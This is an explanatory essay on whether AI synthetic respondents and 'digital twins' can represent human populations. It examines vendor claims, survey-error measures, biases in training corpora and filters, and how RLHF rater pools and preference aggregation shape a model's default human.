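# Can AI stand in for people in general? Synthetic users, demographic representation and the default human

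## What is claimed when an AI is said to represent people

Market researchers, designers and social scientists learn what people think mostly by asking a sample of them. Some now ask an AI language model instead and treat its replies as those of customers, voters or patients. A model that answers survey questions in place of a person is called a synthetic respondent, and one that plays a product's user in an interview or design test is called a synthetic user. Whether either can stand in for people depends on which people are meant and what "stand in" means, and sellers and buyers often leave this unspecified.

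CVS Health, the American pharmacy company, wanted to know how to get patients to take their medicine, since millions never fill a prescription and many others stop partway. *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that the company used "agentic twins", AI versions of real people supplied by a start-up called Simile. CVS Health's white paper, *The Flight Simulator for Management*, describes how researchers first checked that the twins reproduced patterns of medication use that CVS already knew. They then ran a MaxDiff exercise, which makes respondents choose between items so that they cannot rate everything as important. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly ranked highest, followed by convenience. When questioned further, simulated patients who were not taking their medicine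 mentioned confusing instructions, anxiety about refill timing and poor service. The work took hours, while CVS would have expected it to take weeks.

The white paper describes in several ways whose priorities these are. It says the twins "behave consistently with the real people they are modeled on", which is a claim about individuals. It also says they show how a subpopulation would behave, such as people newly enrolled in Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, and it calls them "an amplification of customer voice". Evidence for one of these claims would not establish the others. It is also unclear how many twins answered the questions about medicine. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that CVS uses 400,000 twins, while CVS Health says only that its simulations rest on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants.

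### How a model answers a survey question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text ends with a survey question and four options, the model might put 70% on option A. A researcher can read that probability directly or estimate it by running the question many times and counting the answers. The 70% measures how strongly the training and the prompt favour A as the next piece of text, not the share of a given population that would choose A. Whether the two are similar has to be tested.

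Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, so it can continue text in the style of many different writers. Post-training, typically with example replies and ratings of its output, then teaches it to respond as a helpful assistant. Either stage can make its answers more like some people's than others'. A researcher can use a persona prompt to tell the model to answer instead as a particular person or a member of a particular group. Silicon sampling repeats this with different demographic profiles to produce a survey sample. A digital twin, which CVS calls an "agentic twin", starts from one real person's interview or earlier answers.

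The rest of the vocabulary comes from survey research. The target population is the set of people a claim is about, such as all adults in the United States or CVS customers on long-term medication. Pollsters question a sample of it, and in a probability sample every member of the target population has a known chance of selection. This lets pollsters generalize from a thousand people to millions and calculate a margin of error. A synthetic sample has no such link to the population, so increasing it from a thousand respondents to a million measures the model more precisely but adds no information about people. This matters when a panel's price depends on its size, as Simile's partly does. "The larger the panel, the higher the price," its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, told the Times in an article reprinted by The Star.

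A survey's topline estimate is its result for the whole population, and its subgroup estimates are the results for parts of it, such as an age group. The usual score for synthetic answers is the mean absolute error, the average gap between synthetic and human percentages with the direction ignored. For a question with K options, where s is the synthetic percentage for an option and h the human one,

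mean absolute error = (|s₁ − h₁| + … + |s_K − h_K|) / K

If people split 50, 30 and 20 percent across three options and the model splits 60, 25 and 15, the gaps are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, for an average error of 6.7. A model can match the overall result and still be wrong about subgroups. Suppose 80% of younger patients and 20% of older ones want reminders by text message, and the two groups are equally large. A model that estimates 50% for each group has an overall error of zero but is off by 30 points for each group.

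### Four claims, and what would show each to be true

People who say that a model represents a population usually mean one of four things, and they often switch between them. One example can illustrate all four meanings. Out of 100 patients, 60 want text reminders and 40 do not.

The most modest claim is that the model answers as a typical person would. If most people would answer yes to a question, the model only has to answer yes. To support the claim, a tester would name the population, define "typical" (the most common answer, or the middle one on a scale) and compare the model's answers with the human results over many questions, including some on which populations differ. Passing this test would still not justify treating "the typical customer" as a person. If 60% of people give the majority answer to each of ten unrelated questions, only about 0.6% give it to all ten, so a model that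 gives all ten majority answers matches almost nobody.

A stronger claim is that a model reproduces a population's spread of answers. If 60 people in 100 would say yes and 40 no, the model's answers should split the same way, with the right proportions within each subgroup and the same correlations between answers to different questions as in people. Supporting this claim requires low error, both overall and within subgroups, against a good human sample, on questions whose results the model could not have learned in training. A second human sample is a useful benchmark because two samples of real people also differ from each other.

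A claim to reproduce one individual has to be tested person by person, on questions that were not used to build the twin. Raw accuracy is misleading in such a test. If 60 of 100 patients answer yes, a model that predicts yes for everyone is right about 60 of them. A model that predicts yes at random 60% of the time gets the spread of answers right but matches only 52 individuals on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). The first model scores higher on individuals even though it represents the population worse. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the score of a model that ignores the person to compare it with.

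People also contradict themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes the work that led to Simile, in which participants answered the same questions again two weeks later and researchers judged each twin against that person's own consistency. CVS Health gives the survey result as roughly 85% on this scale. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, such a twin would match 68% of them. This result is evidence about individuals, whereas the CVS ranking of reasons for taking medicine describes a population. Individual accuracy does not automatically carry over to the population, because if every twin is slightly too trusting of pharmacies, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

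The last claim is that a model expresses "human" values or preferences. Its target population is everyone, so the evidence would have to include people from many societies and show what the model does where they disagree. No single answer to a disputed question can match all their views. Somebody has to decide whether the model should give the majority's view, a compromise or several views side by side, and survey data can inform that decision but not settle it. Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale* summarises Park's ambition as encoding the diversity of people's values, preferences and tastes. That is a claim about capturing variation among people, which is easier to test than a claim about "human values" in the singular.

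### The default human

The default human is the kind of person a system assumes, depicts or speaks as when nobody has specified one. The problem of a default human is older than language models. In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that their field had based its account of "people" on a narrow and unusual group, whom they called WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They cited a count of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population.

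A narrow sample does no harm if people are alike in the respect being studied, but the 2010 paper's main contribution was to collect evidence that they often are not. One example was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari saw almost no illusion. The Americans were at the far end of the range across societies. If even visual perception varies this way, opinions about pharmacies may vary at least as much.

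The linguistic idea of markedness helps explain why nobody noticed for so long. Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson developed it in the 1930s. In many pairs of terms, one is plain and doubles as the general name, while the other carries an addition, as in "lion" and "lioness" or "nurse" and "male nurse". The dominant group of people tends to go unnamed while other groups get a label, so football has a World Cup and a Women's World Cup. Psychologists could report on American students simply as "participants", whereas a study in rural Kenya would probably have named Kenya in its title. A product team that speaks of "users" and "older users" is already partly assuming that users are younger by default.

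Sellers of synthetic research know that AI models can misrepresent people. CVS Health warns that generative models, used naively, drift towards an "average internet persona" with stereotypes and majority opinions. An average of internet text would not be an average of people, because some people write a great deal online and others write nothing. CVS Health's remedy is to model individuals, but whom the results represent then depends on which individuals took part.

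### Who makes the claims

Simile has the most money behind it. On July 30, 2026, it announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion, less than six months after raising $100 million, The Star reports. The investors include CVS Health's venture arm, so CVS has a financial interest in the company it praises. In *The Simulation Company*, on its website, Simile says it is developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale". Daily Research News' *Funds and Two Billion Valuation for Simile* (2026) quotes its mission as "to simulate all eight billion people on earth, accurately and honestly". Its current base is much smaller, consisting of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans, later data from a few million people, and a partnership that Simile describes as anchored in the polling firm Gallup's probability-based national panel. Simile puts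 its accuracy at 85% to 99%, depending on the scenario and population, but Dina points out that these are the company's own figures.

Aaru, founded in 2024, bases its agents on populations rather than on interviewed individuals. *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that Aaru gives each agent an age, income, postal code and other attributes, and questions thousands of them. It raised money in December 2025 at a headline valuation of $1 billion, though some investors paid a lower price. Its recurring revenue was under $10 million a year. Its clients include McDonald's and the accounting firm EY, and it has a separate product for governments that want to know how citizens will respond to a policy.

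Aaru's claim differs in kind from Simile's survey results. On its homepage, Aaru promises to become "more accurate than any survey or traditional research", arguing that people misreport their own behaviour. That claim has to be tested against what people do, so matching a survey would not support it. Roytburg relays the firm's favourite example, an EY study in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager. Aaru's agents gave a figure of about 40%, and the co-founder Ned Koh puts actual retention at 20% to 30%. The agents were closer than the survey but still at least ten points off, on one question that the seller picked. Aaru's *What we're doing here* says only that simulations "often" beat asking people directly. The firm also failed to predict the behaviour of Donald Trump and Jerome Powell from decades of public statements, and Koh concluded that for some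 people no amount of data is enough. So one of the two best-known companies in this market doubts that the other's starting point can work for everyone.

Synthetic Users, a firm that sells AI interviews for $2 to $60 each, offers on its homepage, *We synthesize brains*, to predict "buyers, CFOs, doctors, voters, policy makers, employees, juries and markets". The same page calls the product a "discovery co-pilot" and says that it does not replace research with real users. In the page's sample interview, a 29-year-old product manager in Austin, Texas, is asked about a typical night shift and fluently describes arriving on a hospital ward for the 10 p.m. handover. The mistake is apparent only when the answer is checked against the job title. In *Two major papers. One shared direction*, the company states that synthetic users have been proved to predict human behaviour accurately. It relies on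 a position paper and on Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, but neither is a test of the firm's interviews.

The largest number comes from MatrAIx, an academic project led from Harvard and MIT that aims at "one synthetic profile per person on Earth". The project describes simulation as a tool for exploration and "not a replacement for real people". *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes 8.3 billion records, each of which can take values on 1,290 attributes such as age bracket, English proficiency and appetite for risk. The records do not correspond to the 8.3 billion people alive. Software draws most of them from estimated distributions, with rules to exclude impossible combinations, and the team takes others from sources such as Amazon reviews, Wikipedia biographies and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

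The paper's main behavioural test measured whether agents followed their instructions. In 366 of 400 trials (91.5%), the agent showed or withheld a trait as its profile specified. An agent told to be cautious passes if it acts cautiously, whether or not cautious people act that way. Li and colleagues are clear that this is a separate question from whether the population corresponds to a real one, but readers may confuse the two when they see "91.5%" beside "8.3 billion".

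### How widely researchers use synthetic respondents

Adoption figures vary widely depending on who runs the survey. Qualtrics sells survey software and its own synthetic respondent model. In its survey of 3,198 market researchers in 14 countries, 69% said they had used synthetic responses in the past year, and 71% expected them to make up most market research within three years, according to Research Live's *Researchers predict synthetic responses will dominate in coming years*. In the next edition, run in the third quarter of 2025 with more than 3,000 researchers, 84% of research leaders and 68% of their staff had experimented with synthetic research, according to Qualtrics' *Research Teams Not Using AI are Four Times More Likely to Lose Organizational Influence* (2025). Leaders were also more likely than staff to be confident in the quality of the data (79% compared with 61%).

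User Interviews recruits human research participants, so it has the opposite interest. Its report, *The State of Synthetic Users*, covers 150 researchers surveyed in May 2026. Of these, 47% were sceptical and wanted more evidence, 24% were cautiously optimistic and 17% were opposed. Some 79% worried that colleagues would put too much trust in AI-generated findings, and nearly 63% said their teams had no guidance on the matter. *Synthetic Users in 2026*, a re-tabulation of the raw data by the consultancy Development Corporate, finds that 8% regularly used tools for generating synthetic participants and another 21% had tried them once or twice.

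Commercial interest probably explains less of the gap than it seems to. The two firms surveyed different populations. Qualtrics surveyed market researchers, who mostly run questionnaires, while 93% of the User Interviews respondents study the users of products, often by talking to them. Having experimented once is also a much lower bar than regular use. The 150 User Interviews respondents volunteered through the company's newsletter, product and social media, so their answers cannot give a rate for the profession. A trade publisher's survey does suggest that attention is rising. Greenbook's *GRIT 2026 Insights Practice Report* (2026) includes synthetic data and personas among the industry's major themes, which they were not a year earlier.

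Use of synthetic users can grow alongside doubts about them, because much of the demand comes from the difficulty of ordinary research. *The Use of Large Language Models in HCI* (Salminen, Amin and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report in which 64% of user research teams were short of time, 46% were short of money and 31% had trouble finding participants. Synthetic users also need no consent forms or ethics review. The article also reports that the company Synthetic Users once advertised "user research without the user", and it argues that a plausible quotation for the slides may seem close enough to a company that cannot measure the value of its research.

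## Whose writing the models learn from

A language model's default human starts with the people who wrote its pretraining text. Someone's way of talking and thinking usually reaches a model only if they write something public, a crawler collects it, and the developer's filters let it through. Every step excludes some people, and some groups are excluded far more than others.

### Who writes

Training data leaves out people without internet access and those who write only to friends. The rest write very unequal amounts. Although anyone may edit Wikipedia, a small number of people produce most of its content, and its editors are disproportionately male and urban, according to research cited in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). To train GPT-2, an early model, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes.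 In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. Professional journalists wrote much of what they linked to. In a public reconstruction of this corpus, 1% of web domains supplied 75% of the documents, with the BBC and the Guardian at the top.

The wider web is less concentrated, but it is not a cross-section of people either. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million websites with an English page describing their creator. About three quarters belonged to organisations. Among the individuals, the most common occupations were in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, and the most common locations were the United States and United Kingdom. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many people whose writing ends up in such a corpus do not know it.

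Some of the text is machine translation rather than a person's own wording. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a public corpus of 365 million English documents used to train several models. Its largest source was Google's patent search website, which translates foreign patents by machine. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English.

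### What the crawler collects

Much of the web text in training corpora comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies part of the public web. Common Crawl says its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. English dominates the crawl. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl put its share at around 45% in December 2023, citing the organisation's own statistics. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 49.5% for August 2026, but it counts websites, not crawled pages. OBDILCI's *MAIN PROJECT-ENGLISH@WEB* argues that such surveys overstate English, partly because they sample popular sites.

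In Common Crawl's August 2026 statistics, 122 of the language codes each accounted for less than 0.1% of pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of the official table. Gujarati has about 65.5 million native speakers, or 0.8% of humanity, but only 0.0127% of the pages, roughly a sixtieth of its share of people. Amharic, with about 35 million native speakers, has 0.0046% of the pages. These percentages depend on automated guesses of each page's main language, and Gujarati speakers may also write in English or Hindi, but neither caveat comes close to explaining a sixtyfold gap.

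In *Expanding the Language and Cultural Coverage of Common Crawl*, Ortiz Suarez (2024) acknowledged that Common Crawl's data "has always been biased towards English content" and invited speakers of other languages to suggest websites. By 2025, 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses, according to Vaughan, a Common Crawl engineer. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is still small next to an archive of two billion pages. The organisation was still working on overlooked languages in mid-2026, Skrenta (2026) reports in *Common Crawl Foundation*.

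A large collection of English text may not represent all English speakers. Dodge and colleagues estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of C4's pages. For every 10,000 pages hosted there, about 340 were hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, even though all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A Nigerian business may well rent space on an American server, so the real imbalance is smaller by an unknown amount.

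### What the filters remove

Developers filter web crawls before training on them, because raw crawls are full of duplicates, computer code, advertising and pornography. For GPT-3, OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%, by removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Because so much is discarded, the rule for choosing pages greatly affects whose writing the model learns from.

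The crudest rule is a block list. C4 excludes every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of the excluded documents by subject and found that only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, law or politics, and documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. They also ran a classifier, trained on tweets and census data, that estimates which variety of English a document is in. The block list removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned.

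A quality filter is subtler. The developer picks some reference text that counts as good, such as Wikipedia and published books, and trains a classifier to tell it apart from random web pages. In the GPT-3 version, the classifier breaks each page into words and learns a weight for each one, positive if the word is typical of the reference text and negative if it is typical of the random pages. For a new page with word features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b,

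score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

The score measures how much a page resembles the reference text. It runs from 0 to 1, and pages with higher scores are more likely to stay in the corpus. A page's accuracy and writing quality affect its score only to the extent that they affect its choice of words.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, whose addresses they could match to census data. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. The individual effects were modest. Doubling local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Combined, the study's coefficients predict a score about 11 points higher for a school in a fully urban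 county where 60% of adults have degrees than for one in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. All the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so a newspaper's location is a poor predictor of its score.

Subject matter had larger effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above pieces about food, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered scores by 5 points. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, so it did not help select for accuracy. It also gave Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama lower scores than fan fiction.

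Lucy and colleagues widened the audit to ten filters, some for quality and some for detecting English. When a filter trained on pages linked from Reddit removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 31% of those by home inspectors. When it kept only the top 10%, it kept 43% of those by game developers. One English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and in others the detector had mistaken the names of people, places and products for foreign text. Common Crawl uses the same detector for its language statistics, so those may also undercount English pages from Asia.

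Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than personal pages, even on the same topic, although Lucy and colleagues had expected polished corporate text to do better. They also found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), the audit closest to current practice, looked for African American Language in 12 open corpora and tested 16 automated filters. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove it than to remove White Mainstream English. However, filtering explains only part of its scarcity. In C4, African American Language made up about one document in 900 before the block list was applied and one in 1,300 afterwards. Most of the shortfall therefore arose earlier, from what people had put online, what the crawler found and what C4's other filters removed.

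Even these small numbers are too high. Deas and colleagues used the same classifier as the C4 audit and had native speakers check its results. Of the documents with the highest confidence scores, only 23% contained recognisable features of African American Language. Many of the misclassified documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so the 42% removal rate probably includes such lists as well as people's writing. Of the C4 texts that did contain the features, the checkers judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker, and some came from companies' social media accounts, so a corpus can contain a group's dialect but little that the group wrote.

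### "People" and men

A group can also write and be written about in large numbers and still not count as the standard case. Women are half of humanity, yet Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found that English web text treats "people" as more like men. They worked with 630 billion words from Common Crawl's May 2017 archive and used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (here 300) summarising the contexts in which it appears. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists u and v:

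similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Words that always appear in the same contexts approach 1. "Scientist" scores 0.767 with "researcher" and 0.036 with "instead".

The researchers compared 30 words for people, such as "someone" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. The words for people were more similar to the words for men than to the words for women, by an average of 0.017. Similarities between words vary little, so this gap is nearly half a standard deviation. The gap was in the same direction but smaller for 538 personality traits and 252 verbs describing what people do.

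The traits also showed an asymmetry that fits the idea of markedness, with men written about as people in general and women more often as women in particular. Words for men were about equally close to traits that raters considered typically male and typically female, while words for women were closer to the typically female ones.

Bailey and colleagues did not simply count pronouns, because writers long used "he" for anyone whose sex they did not know, which partly explains why "he" is more common than "she" in books and news. Their result describes web text from 2017, and what a current model assumes about an unspecified person has to be measured separately.

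### How a majority becomes a default

There is some evidence that patterns in a corpus reappear in models trained on it. Dodge and colleagues asked a model trained on C4 294,000 questions in which it had to choose between people of two ethnicities, for example to say which one was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with favourable answers and "Arab" with unfavourable ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers did not train another model on different text, so they could not show that the text in C4 caused the model's answers.

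A model's output can also exaggerate the proportions in its training text, even if the model has learned them perfectly. Suppose that 60% of the relevant text describes a nurse's patient as a man and 40% as a woman, and that the model assigns exactly those probabilities. If the software always picks the most likely continuation, the patient will be a man every time. The same thing happens when no group has a majority. If three groups make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the text, only the first will appear in the output.

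Most software instead draws at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how strongly it leans towards likely continuations. At temperature T, an option with original probability pᵢ gets the new probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T))

At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the 60/40 split becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69/31. A 90/10 split becomes about 99/1, so small minorities lose the most. Anyone running a silicon sample therefore needs to know the temperature. A thousand answers at a setting near zero are close to one answer repeated a thousand times. Setting T to 1 avoids this distortion, but it cannot correct probabilities that were already wrong, and post-training changes them again.

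The opposite error occurs because writers seldom mention what they and their readers take for granted, so text can underrepresent the most common case. If writers described 900 female nurses and 100 male ones, but mentioned the sex of 2% of the women and 40% of the men, the text would identify 18 nurses as women and 40 as men. A model trained on those labels alone would estimate that 69% of nurses are men, when the true figure is 10%.

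What people leave unstated also limits the audits. Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, partly because people state them less often on "about" pages. So we can't tell how a model will treat a group by counting how often a corpus mentions it. The model's answers may treat a majority as if it were everyone, or they may hardly mention it because people saw no need to write about it.

### What outsiders cannot check

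These audits cover public corpora and filters that researchers could obtain or reconstruct. Leading developers do not publish their training text. OpenAI described GPT-3's filter in some detail but did not identify the source of the books in its training data. Deas and colleagues could not examine the corpora behind OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3, and relied partly on open corpora that attempt to replicate commercial ones. Developers apply several filters in sequence, but Lucy and colleagues tested each one separately. They found that prominent commercial models often lack the documentation needed to study the combined effect.

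For most commercial models, outsiders cannot find out what share of the training text is in Gujarati, whether a block list removed discussions of same-sex marriage, or how much of the text that appears to be African American Language is advertising. A company that buys synthetic respondents built on such a model usually cannot find out either, but it can compare the model's answers with those of the people the respondents are meant to represent.

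## Whose judgments and design choices shape the answers

Millions of people wrote the text that a model learns from in pretraining, but post-training depends on far fewer. For the best-documented early assistants, a few dozen paid workers compared answers. Their choices, along with rules and settings that the developers picked, determine which of those millions of writers the model's answers normally resemble.

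### From comparisons to an assistant

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote example replies to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written replies to the same prompt. The team used the pairwise comparisons from these rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that gives a reply to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

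Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every reply a score r and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose a developer pools its raters and 65% of them prefer A to B. The formula then puts A's score ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, above B's.

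Raters can prefer answer A to answer B by 65% to 35% for different reasons. Every rater might waver and pick A 65% of the time, or 65 raters in 100 might always pick A while the other 35 always pick B. In the first case the choices for B are noise, but in the second they come from a group of people who want something else. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats raters as interchangeable, so it treats the choices for B as noise in both cases.

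The next step turns a modest lead into a near-certainty. Developers want high scores, but they also want to keep the assistant close to the model they started from, so they subtract a penalty for drifting away from it. The strength of the penalty is β. With two possible replies, the ideal result of this training is

share of A / share of B = (starting share of A / starting share of B) × (0.65 / 0.35)^(1/β)

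If the starting model gave both replies equally often and β were 1, the assistant would give A 65% of the time. But developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). At 0.1, the formula raises the 65-to-35 ratio to the tenth power, which makes it about 488 to 1. The assistant then gives A 99.8% of the time, even to the 35% who preferred B.

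Real training only approximates this ideal, and the result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave B 999 times in 1,000, the same calculation leaves A with only a third of the replies, so the pretraining text would outweigh the majority of raters. A reply that the starting model never gives cannot appear after training, whatever the raters prefer. Xiao and colleagues (2024) observed this in two small models and called it "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

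With more than two answers, pooling also affects what kind of answer wins. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 51 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 51% of the time. B beats A 49% of the time and C every time, so it averages 74.5% and gets the highest reward, even though most raters put A first. This ranking favours answers that few people object to, which critics of the Borda rule say can be bland.

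Small technical decisions can reverse the result. A wins if developers reduce the raters' choices to a majority verdict before training, as many do. A also wins if C is left out of the candidates, even though C was nobody's first choice.

### Who the raters were

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They tested applicants partly on agreement with the researchers' judgments, with a soft cutoff at 75%. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

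Nineteen contractors answered a survey about themselves. About 22% were Filipino (roughly four people), 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a degree. The contractors agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. To save money, the team had only one person label most comparisons, so it usually could not tell from the data whether a particular answer was controversial.

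Other early projects drew on different but similarly narrow pools. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the raters for OpenAI's earlier work on summaries were more likely to be white and American. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) relied on around 30 regular workers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. About 15 of them were Americans from the crowdwork site MTurk, and they supplied 80–85% of this group's comparisons in a typical week.

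Developers now disclose less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documentation of six model families, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. He found nothing from OpenAI about how it selected raters after the 2022 paper. Anthropic states in its Claude 3 and 4 documents that it uses several data-work platforms, and Google states in its Gemini documents that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity in "certain" data projects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that in 2023 every company it assessed was opaque about the labour behind its data. In 2024, several companies newly disclosed that they used no human labour to create training data.

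Such companies may be using another AI model as the rater. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) examined four open chat models, three of which had been trained on GPT-4's preferences. The judgments of OpenAI's unknown raters may therefore have shaped other developers' assistants too.

### What a claim about "human preferences" needs

Whether a narrow pool of raters is a fault depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Raters can be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can provide evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they can hold authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, as a jury's or a legislature's does.

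Which people a company should consult depends on what it wants their judgments for. If it wants them to act as an extension of itself, it can sensibly select people who agree with it and overrule them when they stray. If it wants evidence about a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, it needs people with expertise. If it wants to know what a community thinks, it needs a sample of that community and has to keep the percentages, because they show how opinion is divided. If the group is to have authority, it must be random or representative, and the company must agree to be bound by the result.

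A claim that a model reflects "human preferences" is a claim about what a population thinks, so it needs the kind of evidence that a good survey provides. Selecting raters who agree with the researchers removes some of the disagreement that a survey is supposed to measure. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and Coyne classes their raters as an extension. Bai and colleagues did not screen for agreement and let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Coyne counts this as evidence, but around 30 workers provide only weak evidence about what other people think.

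A representative pool matters less for much of what raters do, such as noticing that a summary omits the main point. Coyne accepts this and recommends splitting the work into tasks, each with its own kind of rater. For example, he would leave an assistant's tone largely to the company but ask a representative group whether the assistant should take sides on a political controversy. A synthetic respondent is meant to report opinions, not settle disputes, so it does not need anyone's authority. But authority matters when a company says the public has decided how its model should behave.

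### Defaults that raters did not choose

Some defaults come from the instructions that raters receive. To stop the assistant from assuming that users are American, OpenAI told its contractors that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" is not necessarily the US president. Similar assumptions that nobody at the company noticed would have remained.

Written principles also shape a model's answers, but more openly than raters' judgments do. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a language model uses it to compare replies in place of human raters. Chalkidis found that an earlier list for Claude drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included instructions to consider non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and 3.7 describe the outcome as alignment with "human values", although the company chose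 the principles.

Members of the public can write the principles instead. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting set. The model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's own principles, and did equally well on language and mathematics tests. Participants also wanted AI to be adaptable for people with disabilities, which Chalkidis thinks is the likely origin of a disability rights principle that Anthropic added for Claude 3. The project is much closer to Coyne's idea of authority than a pool of contractors is, but that authority could come only from Americans.

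Answers also depend on the system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer or client company places before the user's message, usually out of sight. If a pharmacy states in its system prompt that customers are in the United States, the assistant will assume so unless the user says otherwise. Researchers who collect synthetic answers through a finished chat product therefore get answers affected by its system prompt, which they may not be able to read.

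The language of the training data also sets a default. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues saw some evidence that the model could follow instructions in other languages, but the judgments about what counts as a good reply came almost entirely from English examples.

### Uneven effects across dialects and countries

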